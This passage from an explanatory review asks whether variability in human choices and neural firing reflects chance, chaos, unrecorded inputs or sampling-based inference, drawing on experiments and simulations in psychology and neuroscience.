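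Wang and Wilson call *d* "deterministic noise" and *r* "random noise", although *r* covers everything that doesn't depend on the four dictated plays, whatever its cause. They found that *d* accounts for 14.25% of the variance of the noise, with a 95% interval from 4.90% to 28.81%. The effect on behaviour is small. If the other terms cancel out and the noise follows a bell curve, a 14% share lowers the expected disagreement from 50% to about 45%.

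In one test, they deliberately left the information term *A*Δ*I* out of the model. The estimate of *d* rose and the estimate of *r* stayed the same, so *d* picks up an influence of the stimulus that the model omits, as it should.

Both parts of the noise were larger when participants had six choices ahead of them. The standard deviation rose by about 7.1 points for *r* and 2.6 for *d*, but the proportional increases were similar. This suggests that people may have looked more random because they paid less attention to the payouts, rather than because the noise grew. If they gave the payouts half as much weight, their choices would be the same as if both kinds of noise had doubled, because only the sign of Δ*Q* matters and doubling every term doesn't change it. Wang and Wilson favour this reading but say that confirming it will take more direct measurements of the brain.

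### Why 14% is a lower bound

The 14.25% estimate is probably too low, because the fitting method tends to underestimate *d*. Wang and Wilson tested the method by simulating choices from their model with known amounts of noise and then fitting the model to the simulated data, a check called parameter recovery. The fits recovered the size of *r* almost perfectly but underestimated *d* by about 32%. Correcting for that error would raise the estimate to roughly 26%. This is a crude adjustment of an average, and it does not reduce the sampling uncertainty. With 65 people, the data are also compatible with an estimate as low as 5%.

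The more important reason is that *d* includes only the effects of the current game. Where participants looked, for how long, and whether they were fidgeting could all affect the choice, but the experiment counts these effects as random. It also counts the effects of earlier games as random. Suppose that whenever the payouts are close, a participant picks the side that won the previous game. What the participant saw completely determines these choices, but they look like coin tosses in this analysis because a game and its repeat usually follow different games.

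Chance therefore accounts for at most the remaining 86% of the variation. A deterministic threshold unit that took its fluctuations from a pseudo-random generator would still score 0% for *d* and 100% for *r*. Wang and Wilson say that all of the remaining variation could be deterministic.

Brain rhythms may be another hidden input. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* reports a double-pass experiment that sorted pairs of identical trials by the phase of the participant's alpha rhythm, a regular cycle in the brain's electrical activity, just before the stimulus. It links that phase to the amount of internal noise. An experimenter who doesn't record the rhythm would miss this influence, though the rhythm may affect only how consistent an answer is likely to be, without determining the answer.

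### Wrong inference or imprecise inference

One explanation for why people's choices vary more than the evidence warrants is that they use a method that is systematically wrong. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a politician who hires two polling companies. Each week company A asks 900 people whether they approve of the politician, and company B asks 100. The best estimate gives A's figure a weight of 0.9 and B's a weight of 0.1. A politician who wrongly assumes that the samples are the same size will take the simple average instead.

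If the true approval rating stays at 60%, the best estimate has a week-to-week standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with about 2.6 for the simple average. The politician's arithmetic adds no randomness, because the same two polls always give the same average. The simple average varies more because it gives too much weight to the company with noisier polls.

Beck and colleagues argue that errors like this are inevitable in complex tasks such as recognising objects. For most such problems, the time needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the brain has to approximate. In their view, these approximations cause most of the variability in behaviour on complex tasks, and noise in the nervous system contributes little.

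The other explanation is that people use roughly the right method but carry it out imprecisely, making different errors each time. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues showed participants a series of up to 16 "cards", each a tilted pattern, at about three a second. Participants then said which of two decks (three in another version) the cards had come from. The decks overlapped, so each card was only weak evidence, and the best strategy was to add up the evidence from all of them. This task is closer to reasoning than the slot-machine task.

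The variation in participants' choices grew steadily with the number of cards, so it built up card by card. If participants had added up the evidence perfectly but chosen their responses erratically, the variation would have been the same after two cards as after sixteen. Poor eyesight could also cause this growth, but only if participants needed a difference of about 20 degrees to judge tilt, and a direct test put their threshold at 2.4 degrees. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 89% of the variation to inference in their first experiment and 96% in their second.

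A person who misreads a series of cards in a systematic way should make the same error when the series is repeated, while a person whose inference is imprecise should give inconsistent answers. In a third experiment, with 18 participants in the analysis, the experimenters presented every series twice, and no participant reported noticing. Participants gave the same answer both times more often than they would have if all their errors had been independent, but they still contradicted themselves on a substantial share of pairs. Systematic errors accounted for 33% of the departure from ideal choices with two decks and 37% with three. The remaining errors, roughly two thirds of the departure, did not repeat when the series did.

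Two familiar biases cause some of the systematic errors: participants gave too much weight to the latest cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal. The experimenters also repeated each series with the cards in a different order, or with their tilts mirrored around the average tilt of the deck. Neither change affects the total evidence, so neither should matter to an ideal reasoner. Because of the two biases, participants were less consistent across these altered pairs than across exact repeats. The biases explain 72% of the systematic errors with two decks and 46% with three. The causes of the rest are unknown, but the method can be used to count systematic errors without identifying them.

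The experimenters also looked for hidden inputs. Participants leaned slightly towards the deck that had been correct on the previous trial, but this effect made up 7% of the systematic part with two decks and 1% with three. Accuracy stayed stable throughout, which counts against effects of practice or fatigue. The experimenters also tested for slowly drifting biases and found none. These checks rule out more than Wang and Wilson could, but they don't cover where a participant was looking or what else came to mind while the cards went by.

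The one third in this experiment and the 14% in the Horizon Task measure different things. Drugowitsch and colleagues measured departures from an ideal reasoner, so a stable habit such as overweighting recent cards counts as systematic error. Wang and Wilson's model already accounted for two stable habits, the preference for one side and the value placed on information, so their 14% is the stimulus-driven part of the remaining noise.

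For the card task, the evidence favours imprecise inference as the larger cause, with wrong inference as a substantial second. Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, with 24 new participants who had to keep track of a deck that was occasionally switched without warning. Participants were right on about 82% of trials, against 88% for the ideal strategy, and most of the noise in their inferences did not follow a fixed pattern. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so the confirmation is not fully independent. People who were noisier in one version of the task tended to be noisier in the other, with a correlation of 0.63, so the amount of noise is fairly stable in each person even though the particular errors vary.

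None of this refutes Beck and colleagues, because their claim is about complex problems and sorting tilted cards into decks is fairly simple. They also note that a wrong method can amplify existing noise. In one of their simulations, two detectors judged the tilt of the same slightly noisy images, and the responses of the one built for the wrong kind of image had a standard deviation 54 times as large. A person with such a detector would often answer inconsistently, mostly because of the wrong method, but researchers using repeated stimuli would class the inconsistency as unsystematic. Participants in the card task judged tilt accurately, so there was little sensory noise to amplify, but noise could still enter at a later stage. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest several possible sources, including that the mind approximates probabilities by drawing a few samples.

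Testing the claim about complex problems would require people to solve the same hard problem twice without recognising it. This is easy to arrange with tilted patterns but harder with arguments, because people remember what an argument was about. Replacing the artists and beekeepers with dentists and sailors would disguise the syllogism, but any change in the answer might then be due to the new words.

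## Noise and chaos in the brain

When people sorted the same series of tilted cards twice, about two thirds of their departure from ideal choices did not repeat, so something inside them must have differed between the two viewings. Their answers don't show what it was, but neuroscientists can record directly from brain cells. In tissue slices and computer models, they can also hold a cell's inputs fixed.

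O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014), in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, list three possible causes of variation from trial to trial. Unobserved influences may have changed. A network of neurons may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow even if every neuron follows fixed rules. Or the molecular machinery of the cells may be noisy. These causes are hard to tell apart in a recording, because each can make a neuron respond differently to the same stimulus.

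### From one neuron to the next

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells push this voltage up or down, and if it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along a thin fibre called the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a narrow junction called a synapse. There the spike may cause a vesicle, a tiny packet of chemical transmitter, to empty into the gap. The transmitter opens pores in the next cell's membrane, which shifts that cell's voltage slightly and may help make it fire.

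The spike depends on ion channels, proteins with a pore that is either open or closed. Thermal agitation, the constant jostling of molecules, flips the channels open or closed. The voltage affects how likely a channel is to open but doesn't determine when it will. In large numbers these flips nearly cancel out. If 100 channels are each open half the time, independently of one another, the number open has a standard deviation of 5, or 10% of its average. With 10,000 channels, the standard deviation is 1% of the average.

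Channel noise is usually small at the cell body because channels are plentiful there. O'Donnell and van Rossum cite measurements of cultured neurons in which the resulting voltage fluctuations were below 0.3 millivolts, while a neuron at rest is typically ten millivolts or more below its threshold. Thin axons and dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, have fewer channels, so noise has a larger effect there. When O'Donnell and van Rossum simulated patches of membrane from a squid's axon, channel noise alone set off spikes in small patches, but almost never in patches larger than about 400 square micrometres.

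Synapses are much less dependable. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) gives the average probability that a spike releases any transmitter as between 0.2 and 0.8 at synapses in the brain, with experiments in living animals putting it towards the low end. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a figure of about 50% in slices of tissue and an estimate of about 10% in the living brain for connections between large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. Each release involves too few molecules for their random behaviour to average out. If ten synapses with a release probability of 0.2 each receive one spike, two release transmitter on average, but about 11% of the time none does.

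When a synapse does release transmitter, the size of the response also varies. The receptors that detect the transmitter open stochastically, and the amount of transmitter in a vesicle depends partly on the synapse's recent activity, as does the probability of release. Someone who knew a synapse's history could therefore predict part of what looks like noise, and Rusakov and colleagues suggest that these changes with recent activity may contribute to the message.

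In simulations of single neurons, synapses add more noise than ion channels do. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* models a neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and finds that unreliable vesicle release spread the timing of spikes by 2.5 milliseconds on average. Variation in vesicle size spread it by 0.03 to 0.6 milliseconds, and ion channel noise by 0.02 to 0.15. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (Singh and Levy, 2017) also ranks synaptic variability above channel noise in a model of a cortical neuron.

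### The same current into the same cell

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how reliable a neuron is without its synapses. They used drugs to block the synapses in slices of rat cortex, injected current into single cells through an electrode, and recorded the spikes.

They first gave each cell the same constant current for 0.9 seconds, repeatedly. The number of spikes hardly changed, but their timing did. The first spike came at nearly the same moment every time, with a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds, while the last had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds, because small variations in the intervals between spikes added up.

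Next they gave the cells a current that fluctuated irregularly, much as the combined input from many synapses does. A computer generated the fluctuations, so Mainen and Sejnowski could repeat exactly the same ones 20 to 25 times. All ten cells could now fire nearly all their spikes in clusters whose timing had a standard deviation below one millisecond. The sudden rises in current made the timing more precise. A slight disturbance can make a cell fire early or late if it approaches its threshold slowly, but a steep rise takes it past the threshold at almost the same moment every time, so differences in timing had less chance to build up.

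Neurons in the living cortex fire very irregularly. In Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment, however, a cell did not fire irregularly when it received the same fluctuating current again. Most of the irregularity must therefore come from the current that reaches the cell body, rather than from the mechanism that produces spikes. That current could differ because other neurons fired at different times, or because the synapses passed on the same spikes differently. The experiment could not separate these possibilities because the synapses were blocked, and Mainen and Sejnowski say they did not address unreliable transmission.

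Their results also show how much unreliable transmission could matter. The cells tended to fire after a rise in current equivalent to about ten ordinary excitatory inputs within 10 milliseconds. If 50 spikes arrive in that time at synapses with a release probability of 0.2, ten get through on average, but about one time in five the number is below 7 or above 13. The same 50 incoming spikes could therefore make the cell fire on one occasion and not on another.

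The one-millisecond figure is also close to a best case. It comes from the most reliable set of trials for each cell, and reliability fell when the fluctuations were weaker or slower. O'Donnell and van Rossum add that injecting current at the cell body probably understates channel noise, because it leaves the dendrites further below threshold than normal input does, and channel noise is weaker there.

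A later study with a much larger sample, *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* (Russo, Stanley and Najafi, 2025), found that reliability depends on the type of cell. It analysed recordings from 1,851 mouse and human neurons, again with blocked synapses and repeated fluctuating currents. A class of fast-firing inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of other cells, was more reliable than excitatory neurons. Human neurons were less reliable overall than mouse neurons, possibly because they are larger, so the rat results are only a rough guide to the human brain.

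Small disturbances can change the firing pattern of even an isolated neuron. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* (Toups, Fellous and colleagues, 2012) describes how cells in rat slices responded to the same fluctuating current at different strengths. The spikes kept nearly the same timing over wide ranges of strength, but at certain strengths a small change shifted them a great deal. Near these points, the cell's small internal noise could make it follow one firing pattern on some trials and another on others, although the current was identical.

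### Restarting a simulated piece of cortex

In a living brain, neurons feed back on one another, so noise in one cell can spread. Nolte and colleagues studied this in a simulation, which can be replayed. Their model reproduces a small block of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, and uses measurements from two-week-old rats. At every synapse, a spike could fail to release transmitter, and vesicles could release it without a spike. Potassium channels were noisy in 1,137 neurons, and every neuron received a very weak noisy current.

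Nolte and colleagues ran the model with no outside stimulus, saved its complete state and restarted it from there twice. The two runs differed only in the random numbers that drove the noise. The researchers measured the distance between the runs by averaging the differences in each neuron's voltage over the whole block. This distance started at zero and eventually leveled off at the distance between two runs that began from unrelated states. It passed half of that final value within 20 milliseconds, but some trace of the shared starting point remained for about 400 milliseconds.

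They then gave both runs the same random numbers, which made the model deterministic, so that the runs differed only by one extra spike in one neuron. The runs still diverged, more slowly than before, and ended up about as far apart as the noisy ones. An even smaller disturbance eventually had the same effect. A current of one picoampere (a millionth of a millionth of an ampere) was applied to each cell for a tenth of a millisecond, and most of the spikes it shifted moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds. Because such small differences grew even when the noise was identical, the network is chaotic.

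Part of the divergence might have come from how the simulation used random numbers. Each simulated synapse takes the next number from its own random sequence whenever a spike arrives, so one extra spike changes which numbers all the later spikes receive. Nolte and colleagues therefore repeated the test with synapses that always release a set fraction of their transmitter and need no random numbers. The runs diverged in much the same way.

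For the opposite test, they kept the noise but removed the feedback. They recorded all the spikes each neuron received in one run and replayed them at the same times in later runs, regardless of what neighbouring neurons were doing. The voltages in repeated runs still separated quickly, but settled closer together than in the full network. When they removed both the feedback and the noise, an extra spike caused only a small disturbance that soon died away. In the full model, then, cellular noise starts the divergence and feedback makes it larger.

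When Nolte and colleagues switched on the sources of noise separately, synaptic noise alone produced almost the same divergence as all the sources together. Channel noise alone produced divergence much more slowly. They estimate that any source missing from the model would have to cause fluctuations of about one millivolt to speed up the divergence, and the channel noise in cultured neurons is less than a third of that. But the model includes noisy channels in only 4% of its neurons, and they name the channel noise missing from the rest as the most important source the model leaves out. The result also depends on how unreliable they assumed the synapses to be. If real synapses often release several vesicles at once, the synaptic noise would be weaker.

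The simulation by Nolte and colleagues shows how quickly such a network's activity would become unpredictable from its starting state if its synapses varied as real ones appear to. It cannot show that synaptic noise is due to chance, because it uses pseudo-random numbers, which the researchers could repeat.

### How an outside signal restores reliable timing

So far the simulated cortex had received no signal from outside. In a living animal, signals from most of the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Nolte and colleagues fed the model spike sequences that other researchers had recorded from the thalamus of anaesthetised rats during whisker movements. They used identical sequences in every trial, but the synapses that passed them on were as noisy as the rest of the model's synapses.

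Some neurons now fired at the same times in every trial, to within milliseconds. To see how much variation the network was still adding, Nolte and colleagues compared these trials with runs with the feedback removed. At times, the difference briefly fell to zero for some neurons, which means that only the cells' own noise remained. Few neurons came close to perfect reliability.

The network remained chaotic while it received input. When Nolte and colleagues restarted the model from a saved state during the stimulus, the two runs diverged about as quickly as they had without one. But they ended up no further apart than any two trials with the same stimulus, which resemble each other more than two stretches of spontaneous activity do. The stimulus draws different states of the network towards a similar response rather than preserving its starting state.

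Direct input from the thalamus does not explain this reliability, because thalamic synapses make up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in the fourth layer and less in the layers below. In one test, each neuron received the thalamic signal together with input recorded during spontaneous activity, so its neighbours could not pass on their responses to the signal. Most neurons then responded much less reliably. The connections that amplify noise when the network receives no signal also spread a reliable response when a signal arrives.

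### One extra spike in a living brain

Experimenters can add a spike in a living brain and look for its effects. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the whisker-touch area of the rat cortex. They found that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. They also measured a rise in the firing rate of the surrounding network after a single spike.

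If each of those 28 spikes produced another 28, there would be 784 at the next step, and activity would soon run out of control. Since it normally doesn't, something must offset the increase, presumably inhibition. Total activity can then stay steady while a different set of neurons fires. London and colleagues measured the amplification and used a theoretical analysis to calculate that it makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts regardless of the stimulus.

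Later experiments have followed the effects across more cells. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake mice, usually adding one to seven spikes, and monitored 100 to 300 nearby neurons. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of these neurons fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. At the study's threshold, about 2.5% would appear to fire more by chance, so most of the increases are real, but the decreases disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. Earlier studies in mice estimated that a spike influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons and mostly causes inhibition, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

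In a further test, Ribeiro and colleagues stimulated up to ten different neurons in turn and trained a computer program to identify, from the activity of the other neurons, which one had been stimulated. It did much better than chance, so the added spikes left a recognisable trace, at least briefly. Both this experiment and the one in rats show that the living cortex amplifies small disturbances, but they do not show that two copies of the same brain would end up in unrelated states, because that would require running one brain twice from the same starting state.

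A single neuron can occasionally affect what an animal does. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* describes experiments in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex caused a whisker movement, and stimulating one in the touch cortex produced a weak but detectable behavioural response.

### Noise that turned out to be movement

Some variation in neural recordings comes from the animal's own behavior, which earlier experimenters did not record. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a ball, while a camera filmed each mouse's face. They made most of the recordings in darkness, so the activity in those could not have come from anything the mice saw.

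They first had to establish how much of the activity was noise in individual cells and how much was a signal shared by many cells. They divided the neurons into two groups and looked for activity patterns that appeared in both. The strongest 128 patterns contained most of this shared activity, and about 67% of the variance within them was reliable, meaning that one group's activity predicted the other's. The rest was specific to one group and would include independent noise in the cells and measurement error.

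They then tried to predict the activity from the video. Facial movements accounted for 21% of the total variance in these patterns, or 31% of the reliable part. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movement, which other researchers often used, accounted for only 11% of the total. An experimenter without a camera would have counted the variation predictable from the face as noise. About 46% of the total was reliable but not predictable from the face. Many neurons shared it, so it can't be independent noise in each cell, but its cause is unknown.

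The finding extends beyond mice resting in the dark. *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* reports that when animals performed a task they had learned well, movements the task didn't require dominated activity across the cortex. Some of these movements came at regular points in each trial, while others came at irregular times and accounted for changes between trials that researchers often treat as noise. Two 2025 studies in mice support this. *Brain-wide presynaptic networks of functionally distinct cortical neurons* finds that activity in the touch cortex reliably predicts both whisker movements and running speed. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* covers more of the brain and finds that movement explains more of the activity in some areas than in others.

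Movement-related activity doesn't necessarily change how an animal sees. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* found that 47% of the recorded neurons in the mouse visual cortex tended to be active during fidgets, but that fidgets did not alter their responses to images. Stringer and colleagues found that the same cells carried activity related to movement and to images, but that the two kinds of activity overlapped very little across the population. A large part of a neuron's variation may therefore have no effect on a judgement about an image.

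Even if a mouse's whisker twitches, recorded on camera, explain why its neurons fired differently, we still need to explain why the whiskers twitched at that moment. A noisy synapse elsewhere in the brain could be part of the cause.

### Generated, amplified or unrecorded

The sources of variation appear to act on different time scales. In the simulation, unreliable synapses and feedback scrambled the exact timing of spikes within tens of milliseconds, but the number of spikes each neuron fired in a second stayed fairly steady. Neuroscientists measure this steadiness with the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. It equals 1 for a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at a constant average rate. The Fano factor was far below 1 for most simulated neurons, but Ribeiro and colleagues found that it was well above 1 in awake mice. Nolte and colleagues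 conclude that the extra variation in the living brain comes from inputs outside the local circuit. An earlier model by other researchers had suggested that synaptic noise and feedback alone could produce this variation, so the conclusion depends on details such as how much harder it is for a neuron to fire again after a spike.

The recordings from mice support the same division. The animals' facial movements and neural activity both changed within about a fifth of a second, but Stringer and colleagues found that the two were related only on a scale of about a second. Movement therefore accounts for some of the slow variation in activity but little of the fast variation. The most likely explanation is that synapses generate much of the fast variation and feedback amplifies it, while much of the slow variation comes from causes that were not recorded. No experiment has measured how much each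 contributes in a living brain, because nobody can yet record every input to even a small patch of cortex.

Much of the variation that synapses generate may never affect a person's answer. If 10,000 neurons carry the same signal and their noise is independent, the noise in their average is only a hundredth of the noise in one cell. Variation that many neurons share does not cancel out. Unreliable synapses would therefore matter most when feedback spreads their effects to many neurons, or when the evidence is so evenly balanced that a small change decides the outcome. The evidence in the card task was often that balanced because the decks overlapped. But the experimenters didn't record the participants' movements or track individual neurons, so the errors that did not repeat could have come from noisy synapses, unrecorded influences or both.

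Chaos also makes it hard to distinguish variability that the brain generates from the effects of inputs that the experimenter did not record. The deterministic version of the simulated cortex had no noise, yet an unrecorded current of one picoampere eventually made two otherwise identical runs differ as much as two noisy ones. If a living brain is that sensitive, recording more of its inputs will improve predictions of its slow changes but will extend predictions of its exact activity by only fractions of a second, whether or not the thermal agitation in its synapses is determined.

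## Whether thinking makes use of randomness

Noisy synapses and chaotic networks can both make a person answer the same question differently at different times. Most researchers have treated this variation as error, but some psychologists think it comes from a sensible way of handling questions too hard to answer exactly. According to their *sampling account*, minds approximate probabilities by drawing a few examples and counting them.

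### Judging a chance from three examples

Suppose someone wants to judge how likely it is to rain on an April day, and the true chance is 70%. They can't calculate this, but they can remember a few April days and count the wet ones. If they remember three, and each has a 70% chance of being wet, all three will be wet about a third of the time. If they took that count at face value, they would be certain of rain, which three days are too few to justify.

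Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, propose that people adjust estimates from small samples as if they had already seen one example of each possible answer, so that two wet days out of three count as three out of five.

| Wet days among the three | How often this happens | Plain proportion | Tempered judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 33% | 40% |
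| 2 | 44.1% | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 100% | 80% |

The same person, with the same knowledge, might therefore say 60% one day and 80% another. If the draws are unrelated, the two judgements will differ about 65% of the time. Tempered judgements average 62%, which is too low, but their typical error (root mean square) is about 18 points, compared with 26 for the plain proportion.

If the person only has to say whether rain is more likely than not, and goes with the majority of the examples, they will say yes 70% of the time with one example, 78% with three and 92% with eleven. Two answers to the same question will conflict about 42%, 34% and 14% of the time. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that this may be why people choose less predictably when they are hurried or distracted, since they would have time to draw fewer examples.

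Sampling can also produce a well-known mistake, the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than "A". If 20% of April days are windy and 15% are both windy and wet, someone who draws a new sample of three days to judge each probability will rate "windy and wet" above "windy" about 22% of the time.

The account predicts the spread of judgements as well as their average. With three examples, it predicts a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance, 8 for one with a 95% chance, and zero for a certainty. Sanborn and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people repeatedly estimated probabilities from memory, such as the chance of rain on a random day in England. Their estimates varied most near the middle of the scale. A model that adds bell-curve noise of a constant size to a fixed answer could not reproduce this pattern,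 even with responses cut off at the ends of the scale.

Another sampling theory, by Costello and Watts, holds that people misread some examples, for instance by counting a wet day as dry, rather than tempering their counts. Someone who misreads one example in five will also average 62% for an event with a 70% chance, and the two theories can give the same average for every other probability too. But as Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) explain in *The samplr package*, the theories predict different amounts of variation. If an event is certain to happen, a person who tempers three examples always says 80%, while a person who misreads examples gives answers that vary. In the human data, the variation falls to zero before the average judgement reaches either end of the scale, as tempering predicts.

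### Variation with a pattern

If people drew each example independently of the last, their errors would be independent too. Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022) tested this with two tasks in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*. In one, 30 people heard beeps at a fixed interval of a third of a second, one second or three seconds, then tapped a key at the same interval up to 1,030 times. In the other, ten people typed animal names as they came to mind, for up to an hour, and the researchers measured the time between names.

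A series of such times can be broken down into slow and fast waves, each with its own strength, or power. Independent errors have equal power at every frequency. If each answer were the previous one plus a fresh error (a random walk), power would quadruple each time the frequency halved. For 21 of the 30 tappers and nine of the ten animal namers, the result was in between, with power roughly doubling each time the frequency halved. Psychologists call this pattern *1/f noise*. It means that an answer is related to answers given long before, as well as to the one just before it, which is known as long-range autocorrelation.

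Most changes from one answer to the next were small, but a few were much larger than expected from a bell curve. All ten people who named animals and 23 of the tappers showed this pattern.

Zhu and colleagues explain both patterns with a kind of sampling that moves in small steps. The mind can easily draw independent examples of April days only if it can reach each one in proportion to its probability. For harder problems, statisticians use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which starts from one hypothesis and repeatedly proposes small changes to it. Suppose a tapper currently estimates the interval at 3.0 seconds and the algorithm proposes 3.2. If 3.2 is more probable, the algorithm accepts it. If 3.2 is half as probable, the algorithm accepts it half the time and otherwise stays at 3.0. In the long run it visits each value in proportion to its probability, though it compares only two values at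 a time. Because the steps are small, successive estimates resemble each other.

A more elaborate version runs several of these searches at once and sometimes swaps their positions, which produces occasional large jumps. Zhu and colleagues compared three sampling algorithms and found that this one best fitted 28 of the 30 tappers. But a simpler algorithm with a single search best fitted seven of the ten animal namers, so the evidence for the elaborate version is mixed.

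Zhu and colleagues compared only sampling algorithms, and they acknowledge that other accounts can describe the same patterns. A mixture of hidden inputs that drift at different speeds, such as alertness and posture, would also make answers depend on much earlier ones. The finding does rule out the idea that answers in these tasks vary only because independent errors are added to a fixed answer.

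Sanborn and colleagues conclude that noise is "a feature and not a bug" of human thought. They compare the search for a good hypothesis to looking for the highest point in a landscape in the dark. Someone who always walks uphill will stop on the nearest peak, but may find a higher one by sometimes stepping downhill. Considering several hypotheses also helps when the likeliest one is a poor guide to action. A driver approaching a crowd of geese on the road may be unlikely to hit any particular goose, but imagining many possible outcomes shows that the driver should stop.

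### Useful method or limited precision

The rival view is that variation is simply a result of imprecise inference, which Drugowitsch and colleagues blamed for most of the errors in their card task. Sanborn and colleagues think sampling could explain such errors, but concede that nobody has applied their model to the tasks used to demonstrate them. They also report that simple sampling came third among the models Stengård and van den Berg compared in a study of visual search.

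Measuring the noise does not reveal its source either. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) found about as much noise in people's confidence judgements as in their decisions. It lists several possible causes, including the influence of earlier trials, changes in arousal and random shifts in the standard people apply.

The view that randomness in thinking is a flaw and the view that it is useful are closer than they sound. A person who could calculate the 70% chance of rain would do better than one who estimates it from three remembered April days. Sampling gives a rough answer when no exact one is available, but it makes judgements vary. That variation is directly useful only in a search, where it helps people leave a poor hypothesis for a better one.

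Yes-or-no choices are poor evidence for separating the readings, because very different kinds of noise produce nearly the same choices. Numerical judgements made under varied conditions would be better evidence. If people sample, giving them time for four times as many independent draws from the same evidence should roughly halve the spread of their judgements. If each step of a calculation adds its own error, extra time need not help, and extra steps should make the judgements more variable, as extra cards did. The readings would be harder to tell apart if people used the extra time to repeat an imprecise calculation and average the results.

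Another test is whether people's answers vary more when the evidence leaves more possibilities open, as they should if people reason by sampling. Noise of a fixed size would not change with the evidence. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* proposes that the variability of neurons' responses, rather than their average, represents how uncertain an animal is about what it sees, and reports that this theory accounts for recordings from the visual cortex. This is good support for sampling in vision, but reasoning about arguments may work differently.

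Choices between gambles help show where the variation arises. Sanborn and colleagues cite a review which found that people reversed their choice about 25% of the time when two gambles had similar expected values. In two experiments where one gamble was better whatever value people put on the prizes, choices were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10.

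The expected values in this example differ by only £1, so if people made errors in the total value of each gamble, they should often choose the worse one. They would rarely do so if their valuation of £30 relative to £10 varied instead, because the first gamble is better for anyone who prefers £30 to £10. The variation therefore seems to enter before the final comparison. But this doesn't settle whether people sample a valuation each time or whether their valuation drifts with their mood.

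### Whether the draws have to be random

Sampling works if the examples come up in roughly the right proportions and nothing about the question biases which ones come to mind. The draws can be deterministic. The baker's transformation, which doubles *x* and drops any whole part, can supply them. Suppose a value of *x* below 0.7 counts as a wet day. If the first value is 0.824, the next two are 0.648 and 0.296. Two of the three are below 0.7, so the tempered judgement is 60%. The next three values give 80%, and the three after that 40%.

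These judgements vary roughly as a person's might, but the starting number determines all of them. The sequence repeats after 100 values, and exactly 70 of those are below 0.7. Successive values are related, so the spread differs slightly from that of independent draws, but Markov chain Monte Carlo has the same drawback. Statisticians normally run their sampling programs on pseudo-random numbers, and this doesn't make the results less useful.

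The brain has no obvious equivalent of a random number generator, so neuroscientists have asked whether ordinary networks of neurons could act as one.

### Neurons that serve as each other's noise

Buesing, Bill and colleagues (*Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, 2011) showed how a network's spikes could be read as samples from a probability distribution. Each neuron stands for a yes-or-no question, such as whether one dot in an image is dark, and counts as "yes" for a short time after it fires. Under certain conditions, the network spends time in each pattern of yeses and noes in proportion to that pattern's probability. The neurons in their model fired at random, with a probability set by their voltage.

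Petrovici, Bill and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic inference with deterministic spiking neurons*, replaced these with simulated neurons that fire whenever their voltage crosses a fixed threshold. Each neuron received a rapid stream of random spikes from outside the network. The researchers gave five neurons a target probability for each of their 32 possible patterns. After ten simulated seconds, the share of time spent in each pattern closely matched its target, even for rare patterns. Much longer runs revealed a small, persistent error.

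They also trained 144 neurons to store images of the digits 0, 3 and 4. When four central dots ruled out a 0 but fitted both a 3 and a 4, the network's activity favoured those two digits, which is a reasonable way to represent the ambiguity. The neurons in these simulations were deterministic, but they relied on noise from outside the network, and the results don't show where a brain would get it.

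Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing*, used a second network as the source of noise. They first showed why a small pool of random sources is not enough. In one simulation, each of 100 sampling units received input from 200 of only 222 sources, so any two units shared about 180. The shared noise pushed units up or down together, and the network visited the wrong patterns too often.

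They then replaced the random sources with a network of deterministic units that excited and inhibited one another. Strong inhibition made their activity partly cancel out, which offset the effect of the shared input. Over a wide range of network sizes, the samples were about as accurate as when every sampling unit had its own source of noise. The method failed when the connections in the noise network were too dense, because its activity froze in a single state.

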